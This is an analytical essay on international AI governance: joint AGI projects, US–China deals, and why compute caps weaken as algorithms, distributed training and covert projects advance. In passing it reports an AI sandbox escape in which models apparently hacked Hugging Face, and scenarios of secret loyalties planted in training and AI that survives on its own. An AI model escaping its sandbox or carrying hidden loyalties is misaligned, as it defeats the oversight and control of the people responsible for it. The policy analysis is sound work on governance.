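Miotti and two co-authors proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) in 2023. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban that work everywhere else and share the benefits of the consortium's work, while companies could still make narrow AI. The consortium would need most of the controls that a halt would need, because its monopoly would last only as long as governments could find and stop other large training runs.

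Miotti's group ControlAI included a smaller version in *A Narrow Path*. Governments that signed the proposed treaty would pool money and experts in the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), a joint laboratory whose main purpose would be to reduce the risk of catastrophe. GUARD could train larger models than private developers, but its models would also be capped in size. Because the plan forbids superintelligence for 20 years, GUARD would spend that time learning how to control advanced AI.

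A design from 2026 goes further and puts most of the world's frontier compute, for both training and inference, under one international body. The body would begin with the largest existing data centers and gradually merge them into a few. All research above a compute threshold would have to take place there, and the threshold would fall as algorithms improved, extending the body's monopoly to smaller clusters. At first, the body could use its most advanced AI only to make AI safer and to build defenses against threats such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Later, countries would get compute back under quotas that took account of population and need.

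The same design gives members ways to stop the body. It would have a strong executive, modeled on the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, but a minority of members, perhaps 30% (any six in a group of 20), could shut down its chips remotely. The data centers would be far from cities, so that as a last resort a country could attack them without killing many people. These powers would make it hard for one member to capture the project. They would also let six governments threaten to turn off AI that hospitals and businesses everywhere depend on, and give hackers a strong reason to steal the shutdown codes.

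None of the three joint proposals has been carried out. They would do more than a national project to end the race, since a merged American project would still be racing China. But rivals would have to agree before any joint project could start, while one government could begin a national project alone.

### One site or many

A single project is easier to guard than half a dozen companies, each with its own offices, suppliers and staff. It's also easier to stop, because one order can halt all the chips, and no competitor gains when the project pauses. These advantages would be greatest in the months when AI was automating its own research and leaders had to decide quickly whether to continue.

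A single project would also make theft more damaging, because a thief could get the best methods of all the merged companies instead of just one company's. If the project's managers chose an alignment method that failed, no other company would be using a different one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests assigning separate teams to competing research agendas, which would help, though the same leaders would still choose which model to train next.

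Thierer objects that government control would replace competition with political choices about which companies and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. His objection is strong against nationalizing everyday AI products but weaker against a project limited to superintelligence, because planners want fewer competitors racing toward it. Aschenbrenner would also let companies return to civilian uses once the most dangerous period was over.

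The hardest problem is who would control the project. Aschenbrenner thinks elected governments, courts and the military have centuries of practice in restraining power, while AI companies' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time they were tested. *America's Superintelligence Project* recommends safeguards similar to the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person could use the technology unchecked. But Gibbons points out that the American president alone can order a nuclear launch. Polls show that this worries most Americans, and some members of Congress have proposed limits. She sees the same danger when the head of an AI company decides alone to release a powerful model. Copying the nuclear system would give that decision to one president instead of several executives.

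In *AI 2027*, executives and officials share control of OpenBrain after the merger, and some of them realize that whoever commands its AIs could take over the country. They could plant secret instructions in the AIs' training, or replace officials and soldiers with AIs loyal to one person. With several competing developers, a rival's AI might expose such a plot. A merged project would need outsiders who could inspect the training and the instructions. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would be a start if Congress gave it the authority to refuse.

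Concentration would also alarm other countries. If the US merged its AI companies under the military, Chinese officials would have good reason to think it was seeking a permanent advantage, and they might speed up their own project or sabotage the American one. Aschenbrenner's offer to share peaceful benefits might reassure smaller countries, but China would be giving up its own project for a promise it might soon be unable to enforce, because the US could become too powerful.

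A government could start with a national project and open it to other countries later. It would then be asking rivals to join a laboratory it had already built on its own territory, with its own staff and a lead in compute. Admitting foreign inspectors from the first day would make the offer more believable, but the project's security officers would object.

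## Getting China to take part

China is the one country besides the US that could defeat a worldwide limit on compute by ignoring it. Its companies train models that trail the best American ones by several months, and Huawei and SMIC can make AI chips in China, although far fewer than Nvidia and TSMC. A government can start a national project without China's agreement, but a halt or a controlled climb needs China to take part from the start. Planners who propose either therefore have to explain why Chinese leaders would agree.

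To get China to take part, MIRI counts on fear of superintelligence, while the AI Futures Project counts mainly on China being behind in AI. ControlAI focuses first on how countries would enforce its rules and later on why they would keep them. Anthropic assumes that the rivalry will continue and relies on an American lead, so its plan doesn't need China's consent, though it thinks a lead would later let democracies get favorable terms from authoritarian states.

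### Fear of superintelligence

Scher and colleagues expect leaders to find the political will they now lack once they understand the danger, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Chinese leaders could agree to a halt without believing that superintelligence could cause extinction, because a halt would also prevent mass unemployment and keep a rival from gaining an overwhelming military advantage. This is probably an easier argument to make to them.

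The agreement's Executive Council would start with only these two powers, and each could gather its own evidence about the other instead of relying on international staff. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow because the two have so much influence.

Chinese concern about AI risk has grown. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had called the results similar to his company's. Some Chinese scientists had already gone further in March 2024, when Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and others agreed with Western colleagues in Beijing that no AI should be able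 to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. *A Narrow Path* proposes making much the same rule law.

These scientists may advise the government, but they don't run it, so it also matters what Chinese leaders fear. The Carnegie Endowment wants talks about kinds of misuse that neither government can contain alone. A government that fears what terrorists or hackers could do with AI has reason to share test results and protect its models from theft. But it will stop training its own models only if it fears the models themselves, and there is much less public evidence of that fear among China's leaders than among its scientists.

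Even if the United States and China both joined, a country outside the agreement might race ahead, and that risk could deter others from signing. MIRI proposes denying chips to outsiders and giving countries reasons to join. Members could use the coalition's data centers for approved purposes, and poorer members would get technical help and pay less toward monitoring. Members would also refuse to import outsiders' AI services and would forbid their own citizens to fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere. So few people can advance the frontier that even a handful of emigrants could make a large difference. The chips outsiders already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

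This answer is strong for most countries, because an outsider would find it virtually impossible to produce the most advanced chips if the US, China and their close allies all refused to help. It fails if the outsider is China, which already has a large stock of chips and its own designers and factories. MIRI's historical examples, the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear program, also offer mixed support, since North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

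### An enforced tie

The AI Futures Project argues that China would join out of self-interest. In its scenario, the US is well ahead in models and chips by 2029, and its extra chips will widen the gap. Chinese leaders share some American worries about the speed of change and can't rule out disaster. They are also losing the race, so, in Alexander's account, an enforced tie would benefit them.

Besides giving China more time, the deal would let its companies copy what they had missed from the training methods that AI projects would have to publish. Companies in several countries would reach the frontier together. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that without such a deal, power is about to concentrate in the US, because the leading AI companies are American and the Chinese ones are followers.

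*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a review of the scenario, argues that Chinese leaders are unlikely to think they are losing. It puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and lists industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, electricity, industrial robots and less advanced chips. Chinese leaders might therefore expect to catch up, or doubt that an eight-month lead would be decisive. Either way, they would have little reason to accept one of the most invasive deals in history. Zhang (2026) argues that China's progress in research, computing infrastructure and industrial AI has made it harder for Washington to keep assuming that its lead will last.

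The AI Futures Project replied that its argument would be much weaker if China caught up, or if Chinese leaders did not realize that a gap of a few months could be fatal. It added that the US would then be more likely to want a deal, since whoever is falling behind has more reason to want one. This explains why one government or the other would be interested, but both have to be interested at the same time. The leading country would also have to want a tie, and its main reason would be fear of what happens if it wins.

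The reviewer also thinks both governments would object to how Plan A settles disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators approve it, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both countries. Governments usually sign agreements so that they can settle such disputes by procedure, and they would hesitate to put their data centers within a rival's reach without one. The AI Futures Project replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and that it would gladly adopt a better one if somebody proposed it. MIRI's two-member council could deadlock in the same way.

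How far behind Chinese leaders feel depends a good deal on chips. Huawei's output remains a small fraction of Nvidia's, and Anthropic notes that Chinese factories still lack extreme-ultraviolet machines and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale. One contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* regards the remaining obstacles as an engineering problem that the state can do little more to speed up. The government can still use its existing chips better through its national computing network, which MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* presents as an underexplored part of Chinese self-reliance. Chinese leaders can therefore expect to be short of chips for years without expecting to drop out of the race. The network might also help them locate chips if they signed a deal.

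American export controls both help and hurt the chances of a deal. While China is short of chips, Washington can offer to relax the controls in return for concessions, as Friedman suggests. But the controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and better Chinese chips make the American offer less valuable and leave more of the supply chain under Beijing's sole control. Anthropic doubts that the controls do much to drive China's effort to make its own chips, because China's main programs for building a chip industry began years earlier and an executive at a large Chinese cloud company dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow self-reliance. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls, but it is right about the dates. The controls probably speed up an effort that Chinese leaders would have made anyway, so an offer of chips is likely to be worth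 more now than in five years.

### Licences in a one-party state

ControlAI wants each country to have a licensing regulator that is largely independent of politicians and can, in extreme cases, dissolve companies. One critic compared this design with how China governs technology, finance and energy, and concluded that it would be fragile there without a major redesign.

China has tried independent regulation before. In 2003, the government created a separate electricity regulator, then merged it into the National Energy Administration ten years later. In November 2020, financial regulators halted Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was to start. The company's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticized them in public. The agencies that oversee AI tend to enforce their rules in campaigns that follow the Party's priorities. A regulator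 in that position might overlook one underreported training run and eventually a dangerous one.

Local officials are another weak point because they often do the daily enforcement but Beijing rewards them for growth. During a national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. They stopped only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. AI companies and data centers also bring a province investment and prestige.

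Companies may do little to stop their own violations. Pinduoduo, a large online retailer, built apps that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with competitors' apps, and its internal oversight bodies were too weak to object. An AI company that behaved similarly could train parts of a model separately, each below the licence threshold, and merge them after passing its audit.

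The Ant case also counts in the treaty's favor, because a government that can stop the biggest share sale in history almost overnight can stop a training run. China's regulators would struggle to defy its leaders, but they wouldn't need to if the leaders wanted the treaty. The critic's remedies build on this. China's civil nuclear regulators sit inside Party-led ministries, yet they work with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI treaty could likewise require competent officials and outside checks instead of independent regulators. Central teams could bypass local governments, and the Party committees inside companies could enforce the rules. ControlAI's plan would then depend much less on licensing and much more on the kind of foreign inspection that MIRI proposes.

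Inspections, however, can't ensure that Chinese leaders will keep wanting the treaty. While China depends on foreign chips, it could lose access to them by breaking an agreement, but that penalty shrinks as Chinese factories improve. *A Narrow Path* doesn't address the danger of a country defecting until its second phase, after the treaty is in force. The critic would offer China the incentives earlier, including a share in the profits of any safe AGI, access to advanced chips with built-in safeguards, and prominent roles for Chinese scientists in GUARD, the plan's joint laboratory.

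### Whether one deal can suit both governments

Friedman's main objection is that two governments can face the same danger and still find no terms that both prefer to carrying on without a deal. This would hold even if Chinese leaders were as frightened as MIRI hopes. Plan A would attract Beijing with access to American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, but those concessions are the ones most likely to make Washington reject the deal. If the terms instead preserved a decisive American lead, Chinese leaders would see them as containment. Even if they fully understood the risks, they might prefer weaker AI that the Party controls to stronger AI that foreigners inspect.

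A simple model shows when this objection succeeds. Suppose that, without a deal, American leaders expect to end up with 80% of the power that AI brings, and Chinese leaders, who are also optimistic, expect 40%. If AI causes a catastrophe, both get nothing. Each government accepts a deal only if its share, allowing for the risk that remains, is worth at least as much as what it expects without one:

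smallest acceptable share = expected share × (1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)

where p is the chance of catastrophe without a deal and q is the chance with one. A deal is possible only if the two smallest shares add up to 100% or less. With q at 15%, Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A, the results are:

| Chance of catastrophe without a deal | Smallest share the US accepts | Smallest share China accepts | Result |
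|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 38% | No deal is possible |
| 30% | 66% | 33% | A deal is possible only if the US keeps about two thirds |
| 50% | 47% | 24% | Both would accept an equal split |

Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI on the present course. American leaders who agreed with him would have good reason to accept a tie, but leaders who put the risk at 20% could not reach any deal, however good the inspections were. The shares in the example are invented, and the two governments might also disagree about the risk. Still, the model helps explain why the US government in the scenario makes its offer only after several alarming incidents.

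Alexander responds to worries about who gains by arguing that advanced AI would create enough wealth to satisfy everyone. But unequal growth could still shift the balance of power, as one of his own examples shows. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the US would pull ahead by a factor of nine in ten years and could easily crush its rival. The parties would therefore have to agree on growth rates as well as on AI.

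Either government could also regret terms that suited it at the start, as its leaders, technology or relative power changed. Friedman argues that monitoring can catch a violation but cannot give a government a reason to stay in the agreement. Chinese negotiators would have particular reason to ask whether the United States would stay, because the Senate must consent to formal treaties, Congress controls the money, courts can intervene, and a new president may want something else. They would also have leverage. According to the Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, China has a chokehold on raw materials, magnets and batteries that manufacturers of robots and self-driving vehicles elsewhere need.

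### What Chinese officials have proposed

China's official proposals are more about access to AI than limits on it. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The Global AI Governance Action Plan that China released there supports risk assessment and gives the United Nations a central role, but contains no cap on training. It also calls for more data centers and computing power, and for help to developing countries that lack them.

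Plan A fits these proposals better than MIRI's halt. Under Plan A, more countries would get frontier AI and data centers, which would answer Li's complaint, and Chinese officials could present the deal at home as a success. Under a halt, China would stop while it was behind. In 2017, China's government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. In *AI 2040*, training stops at about that time.

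Chinese experts outside government have been more open to working with the US. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. It wants the two countries to cooperate on developing AI as well as governing it, but a halt would rule out much of that development.

The United States and China have one notable agreement on AI, a 2024 pledge by their presidents "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, the pledge was sensible but is not a model for an AI safety agreement, because a safety agreement would probably restrict China's AI development, which the Chinese government is far less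 likely to accept.

AI was also on the agenda when President Trump met Xi in 2026, alongside trade, Taiwan and Iran. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders should discuss two risks, weaponization and runaway AI. An American columnist who met Party advisers and AI lab directors in Beijing describes a less promising exchange in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. When he mentioned that the US and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade to work toward nuclear coordination, his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark proves little, but the precedent Americans like to cite did end with the collapse of the country in China's position.

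The Carnegie Endowment considers a grand bargain "neither realistic nor desirable" and would start with narrow talks on extreme risks. Friedman would begin with advance notices, crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific catastrophic abilities and limited access to declared civilian data centers. MIRI's staged version starts in much the same way, so people who disagree about the final goal could support the same early steps. Chinese leaders would give up little by taking them, so their agreement would not be much evidence that they would later accept a cap.

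### The odds of adoption

*AI 2040* gave Plan A a 3–15% chance, and Kokotajlo has since become a little more hopeful. In the Lawfare interview of 3 August, the host, Kevin Frazier, said that Kokotajlo had raised his own figure for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his figure for Plan D, the race, from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo made these changes after OpenAI's sandbox escape in July, in which the models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. His earlier 15% was the top of the range in *AI 2040*, so his co-authors were presumably no more hopeful than he was.

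Each of these figures combines the chance that Washington makes an offer with the chance that Beijing accepts it. If Washington had a 30% chance of making an offer, for example, Kokotajlo's 18% would imply a 60% chance that Beijing would accept it.

Kokotajlo has also had second thoughts about how the scenario begins. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, criticized it for reinforcing the idea of a race with China when the more likely result is that both countries lose control of their AI. Kokotajlo conceded that Ngo may be right. Little of importance happens in the scenario until the US and China make their deal, and Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to adopt matching rules. He expects domestic rules to be easier to pass, and thinks China would be more likely to join if good rules were already working in the US.

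He also told 80,000 Hours that Chinese companies build largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. That may be true once the Chinese companies have caught up, but until then the gap would narrow. Chinese leaders would have better evidence that the American offer was sincere. But they would also have less reason to think they were losing, and the AI Futures Project expects them to accept mainly because they would think so.

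## Keeping the controls effective as algorithms and hardware improve

A deal between the US and China would begin to weaken as soon as it took effect, even if both governments kept to it. Developers would find ways to train equally good models with less compute, so the AI they could build under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would keep improving. Engineers would get better at training one model on chips in separate places, and users would get more out of existing models by running them for longer.

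### Which changes a government can undo

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Rating | Changes |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new ones; distributed training improves; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; alliances shift or war breaks out |
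| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or heavier inference get around training caps; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, releases one, or releases an AI that can survive on its own |

Governments can change their policies, replace faulty monitoring equipment and, with enough effort, round up many scattered chips, but they can't withdraw an idea or prove that every copy of a model is gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training creates many copies along the way.

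The ratings cover only how reversible a change is, not how likely it is or how soon it might happen. Barnett thinks nobody will recognize a point of no return in advance, so he wants governments to act early. He recommends tracking chips, keeping the chip supply chain concentrated, developing monitoring equipment, watching AI capabilities and talking to China. He would also steer small buyers toward renting chips in the cloud, because the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast, even though most computing power is still in a few large data centers. These measures are fairly cheap, but none of them slows improvement in algorithms, which he considers almost impossible to reverse.

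### How quickly a cap goes out of date

To keep the best permitted model at a constant level of ability, governments would have to lower the cap each year:

cap after t years = 10^24 ÷ r^t

where r is how many times less compute a given ability needs with each passing year. Barnett cites estimates of r between 3 and 60. At 3, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 in about 4.2 years. At 60, it would have to do so in about 1.1 years.

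The two estimates measure different things. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which tracked the decline in the compute language models needed to predict text equally well. Scher and colleagues use it to argue for their agreement. The figure of 60 comes from a December 2025 post by Scher on "catch-up" progress, meaning how much less compute a later developer needs to match an existing model's ability. The later developer can copy published methods and train on the leading model's output, which may explain some of the difference.

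The catch-up figure is probably more relevant for a cap, since a cap fails once anyone can reach a dangerous ability below it. But it may overstate the pace during a long halt. If nobody trained anything better than today's models, developers would eventually run out of things to copy, and further gains would need new research.

The amount of hardware that people may keep without monitoring would have to shrink at the same rate. MIRI's agreement starts at 16 H100-equivalents:

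| Years after the deal | Cap in FLOP, if r = 3 | Unmonitored chips (H100e), if r = 3 | Cap in FLOP, if r = 60 | Unmonitored chips (H100e), if r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 16 | 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 | 4.6 × 10^18 | Less than 0.0001 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.2 | 7.7 × 10^16 | Less than 0.0001 |

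Home computers are several times weaker than an H100, so the rules would start to cover them after about four years at the slower rate, or about one year at the faster rate. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

The table assumes that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is already as capable as the parties can accept. MIRI chose a cap below the level where it expects danger, and each tenfold margin adds about two extra years if r is 3, but only about seven months if r is 60.

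Both estimates also come from years when researchers were free to look for improvements, and a deal could slow that progress. For a cap with a hundredfold margin to last the 20 years that ControlAI wants, the compute needed for a given ability could fall by a factor of at most about 1.26 a year. Algorithmic progress would have to slow to about a fifth of its historical pace if r is normally 3, and to about an eighteenth if it is 60. One commenter on Plan A doubted that regulators could slow it by more than half. At half speed, the margin would last about eight years under the lower estimate and a little over two under the higher.

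Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years. By the first one, the cap might need to be 27 times lower, or 216,000 times lower at the faster rate. The agreement's technical staff could tighten the limits sooner, subject to approval by the US and China. They could also test models trained in the permitted range to see how capable a model can now be with a given amount of compute.

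### Training across separate sites

Newer distributed training methods need much less communication than ordinary training because each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. Barnett cites research on such methods that frontier companies published in 2026, as well as a smaller group that trained a 72-billion-weight model over the internet on machines whose owners did not have to trust one another.

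The largest training run across separate locations was reportedly about 0.1% of frontier scale. Relative to the largest runs of late 2025, that would be about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is half of MIRI's cap and 50 times the level at which MIRI's agreement begins to require approval. Distributed training is therefore a more immediate problem for a halt than for Plan A, in which the declared projects keep moving further ahead.

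Spreading a frontier training run over many small sites would still be a huge undertaking. On MIRI's assumptions, matching the largest training runs of late 2025 within a year would take about 1,000 clusters of 16 H100 chips, even if distributing the work caused no loss of efficiency. Those 16,000 chips would have cost about $500 million in 2025, and investigators would have a good chance of noticing purchases on that scale.

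MIRI's agreement has one safeguard against this problem. A cluster needs monitoring if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, even if they are slower than 16 H100s. Limited memory makes it harder for a small site to hold its own copy of a large model. Barnett suggests that if this weren't enough, governments could lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or give the job to intelligence agencies. Each step would affect more people who have no interest in training a dangerous model, and he expects a competent adversary might evade the internet providers' checks.

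The agreement also bans research on training methods that would work outside monitored facilities. The ban would slow further progress, but it wouldn't remove the methods that researchers have already published.

### Older models and cheaper methods

A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, which a training cap does not prevent. Barnett sees hope in the possibility that reaching a dangerous level this way would take so much compute that only large data centers, which inspectors would already be watching, could do it. If it took little compute, governments would have to monitor what small clusters were running, which is far harder than stopping large training runs.

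MIRI's draft agreement is unclear about whether it bans research on inference. Its notes say the research ban has to cover better algorithms for running models as well as training them. But the article that sets out the ban mentions only training methods, and the agreement's definition of frontier methods excludes techniques such as prompting, which leave the weights unchanged. Negotiators would have to settle this, because better prompting or longer reasoning could make a model trained before the agreement much more capable.

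A sudden breakthrough would be worse for a compute cap than steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress in one step. If the compute needed fell steadily by a factor of three each year, governments would have plenty of warning that a cap was becoming too high, but they might have none before another breakthrough like the transformer.

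People learn from far less data than AI models do, so Scher and colleagues suspect that much more efficient methods exist. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, estimated the human brain's computing power at about 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of a single H100. Such estimates vary enormously, but if this one is about right, anyone with the 16 chips that MIRI's agreement allows already has enough hardware for human-level AI and lacks only the method.

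One of Plan A's authors, replying to a reader in the comments on Mowshowitz's review, thinks such a discovery is unlikely. Sudden improvements that work with much less than frontier compute have been rare, and researchers have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement largely agrees and estimates, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having large amounts of compute. If that is right, limiting chips also slows the search for better algorithms, and a cap would last much longer than the table suggests.

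### Banning the research

MIRI's proposed agreement would address this problem by restricting research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training it outside monitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Work on particular uses of AI, such as diagnosing disease or modeling the climate, could continue. Officials would decide which of the restricted research to monitor and which to ban.

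This is feasible only if few people can do the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. Under the agreement, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track who employs them, and place auditors in the organizations most likely to break the rules.

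Precedents for restricting research and the spread of technical knowledge are mixed. Since 1946, American law has treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. The courts have not settled whether this violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. An international center founded in 1994 gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, and AI researchers who lost their jobs under a halt would need something similar. The American restrictions on cryptography, which lasted until 1996, are less encouraging, because strong encryption spread around the world anyway.

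Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret effort with many researchers and chips, but are less sure the agencies would notice a few people working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers. Chip inspectors would miss that group too, so the research ban and the training cap are both weakest against small groups like this. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a government that kept inspectors out of its military data centers might also keep them out of classified research.

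### Publishing the research

The AI Futures Project recommends nearly the opposite. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, favors "total research transparency", in which AI projects immediately publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments but keep the weights, much of the training data and a few other details secret. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an outside commentary, calls this the "beating heart" of Plan A and notes that anyone could then run almost any experiment that an AI researcher can.

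Training and experiments would take place in special data centers, and other data centers would run approved models for customers. To protect the weights, the research centers could send out only about one megabyte a second. At that rate, someone could still send out a model the size of today's largest open ones in twelve days. A small model would take less time, so the speed limit wouldn't be enough to protect it. The planners would also copy everything sent out into a public database, where outsiders could look for signs of theft.

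The planners accept that openness helps anyone running a secret project. Their main protection is to have the two governments limit how fast companies improve algorithms, so that there are fewer new ones to leak. They expect openness to slow this progress too. Today, a company's lead depends mostly on knowing better algorithms than its rivals. If every discovery immediately became public, companies would have much less reason to look for new algorithms, particularly ones that would make their AI harder to monitor.

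The supplement gives rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under different rules:

| Rules | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|
| Total research transparency | About 67% |
| Research inside a secure area, with censored reports to the public | About 47% |
| Researchers and auditors live on site and can't send anything out | About 14% |

The planners say they are not security experts and would welcome better estimates. By their current estimates, if openness led companies to produce 30% less new algorithmic progress than they would under the rules for a secure area, a secret project would learn no more than it would under those rules. To match the strictest rules, openness would have to cut new progress by almost 80%. A 30% reduction seems possible, but one of almost 80% would be very difficult.

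The planners accept the extra leaks because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Under today's secrecy, officials deciding whether a new design was safe would depend on experts from the company they were regulating. If the research were public, academics and rival companies could check the safety arguments, and many more people could work on alignment with the latest models.

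A critic in the discussion of the announcement thinks openness would be a disaster. The critic argues that most technical progress comes from researchers giving their ideas away, as Google's did with the transformer, and that someone might publish an algorithm that made AI superhuman on modest hardware, which would make limits on giant data centers useless. The critic would restrict advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances, make spreading it a serious crime, and station Chinese and American researchers in each other's labs.

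Another participant replied that both governments would then know about any such algorithm, and each could run it without the other finding out. This is a good objection to relying on secrecy, but it applies to openness too, since publishing the algorithm would give it to both governments and everyone else. The critic would rather have two governments hold it than the whole world, but still puts the chance of human extinction within three years at 95% if only those two have it. The critic wants secrecy in order to delay the discovery.

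Kokotajlo said he was open to stricter rules if the political will appeared, but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Openness is better than secrecy if it prevents dangerous discoveries, either by removing companies' reasons to look for them or by giving regulators enough warning. It would do little to stop an academic from making such a discovery by accident and publishing it the same day.

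### When AI does the research

Both remedies work mostly by changing what human researchers do. Barnett warns that limits on researchers would be far less effective once AI could automate AI research, because AI could then improve algorithms quickly just by running. MIRI's agreement lets existing models keep running, and Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter.

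Evidence from 2026 makes that judgment harder to rely on. Epoch AI's test suggested that AI can't yet automate AI research, but Anthropic's models did far better than two human researchers on the open safety problem that IFP describes. That problem had a clear score, which suits AI, and choosing which problems to work on is harder for it. But much of the work of making algorithms more efficient also has a clear score. Barnett lists the race to automate AI research among the trends that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI.

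A halt signed in 2027 would leave more capable models in use than one signed in 2025. Inspectors might then have to check what an approved model was working on, as well as whether it was approved. Scher and colleagues consider checking a model's work much harder than detecting new training. Tracking 5,000 human researchers would achieve little if a permitted data center could run more than 5,000 AI researchers.

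Plan A covers this in more detail because it assumes AI will do research from the start. AIs that work on AI would run only inside the research data centers, under strict controls. AIs that design robots or chips, or study engineered pandemics, could run elsewhere, but their operators would have to record what the AIs did. Ordinary customers could use AI without anyone keeping a record, but only models behind the frontier. MIRI could adopt similar rules, but its halt would become more intrusive for people using existing AI.

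### How far a hidden project could get

Plan A also has to keep its declared projects ahead of a hidden one until the world is ready for superintelligence. The author who replied under Mowshowitz's review said that a covert project, like the one with 500,000 H100-equivalents in *AI 2040*, would have about 30 times less compute than the leading labs had before the deal. The world's stock in 2029 is 400 times as large as that project, so the two ratios seem to disagree, but they refer to different totals:

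| Hidden chips (H100e) | Compared with | Hidden project's share |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 200 million: all AI chips in 2029 | 0.25% |
| 500,000 | 100 million: roughly the half used for AI research and development | 0.5% |
| 500,000 | 15 million: one leading lab, implied by the factor of 30 | 3% |
| 1.5 million | 200 million: all AI chips in 2029 | 0.75% |

Fifteen million is a plausible size for a leading lab, since it is at the low end of Dean's forecast for the largest developers.

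The last row comes from Plan A's supplement on covert projects, as quoted in a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*. The supplement estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the US clear evidence, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The post's author replied that this figure doesn't yet account for the chance of detection. The scenario's project is within the range but only a third the size of the median.

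Alexander expects governments to miss 1.5% of each country's chips. That figure is near the top of the supplement's range, but the range is a share of the world's chips, so he probably overstates how completely the US could account for China's.

The planners expect a hidden project to be slow because its researchers could run far fewer experiments than the declared labs. The researchers would also struggle to use the expert-level AIs on sale to the public, since the companies running those AIs would watch for forbidden research. The author who gave the factor of 30 estimates about a 10% chance that a hidden project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The remaining 90% includes projects that governments discover, so it isn't the chance that a project would need more than a decade.

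At half speed, 500,000 H100 chips could repeat the largest training runs of late 2025 in about three weeks. A run of 10^28 FLOP, 20 times as large, would take about 15 months. If better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold a year, a model that took 15 months to train at the start would take about seven weeks two years later. How slowly the project moves therefore depends on how much compute expert-level AI needs, which nobody knows, and on how well governments limit algorithmic progress. Limiting that progress is especially important because Plan A would publish most of the algorithms that companies still found.

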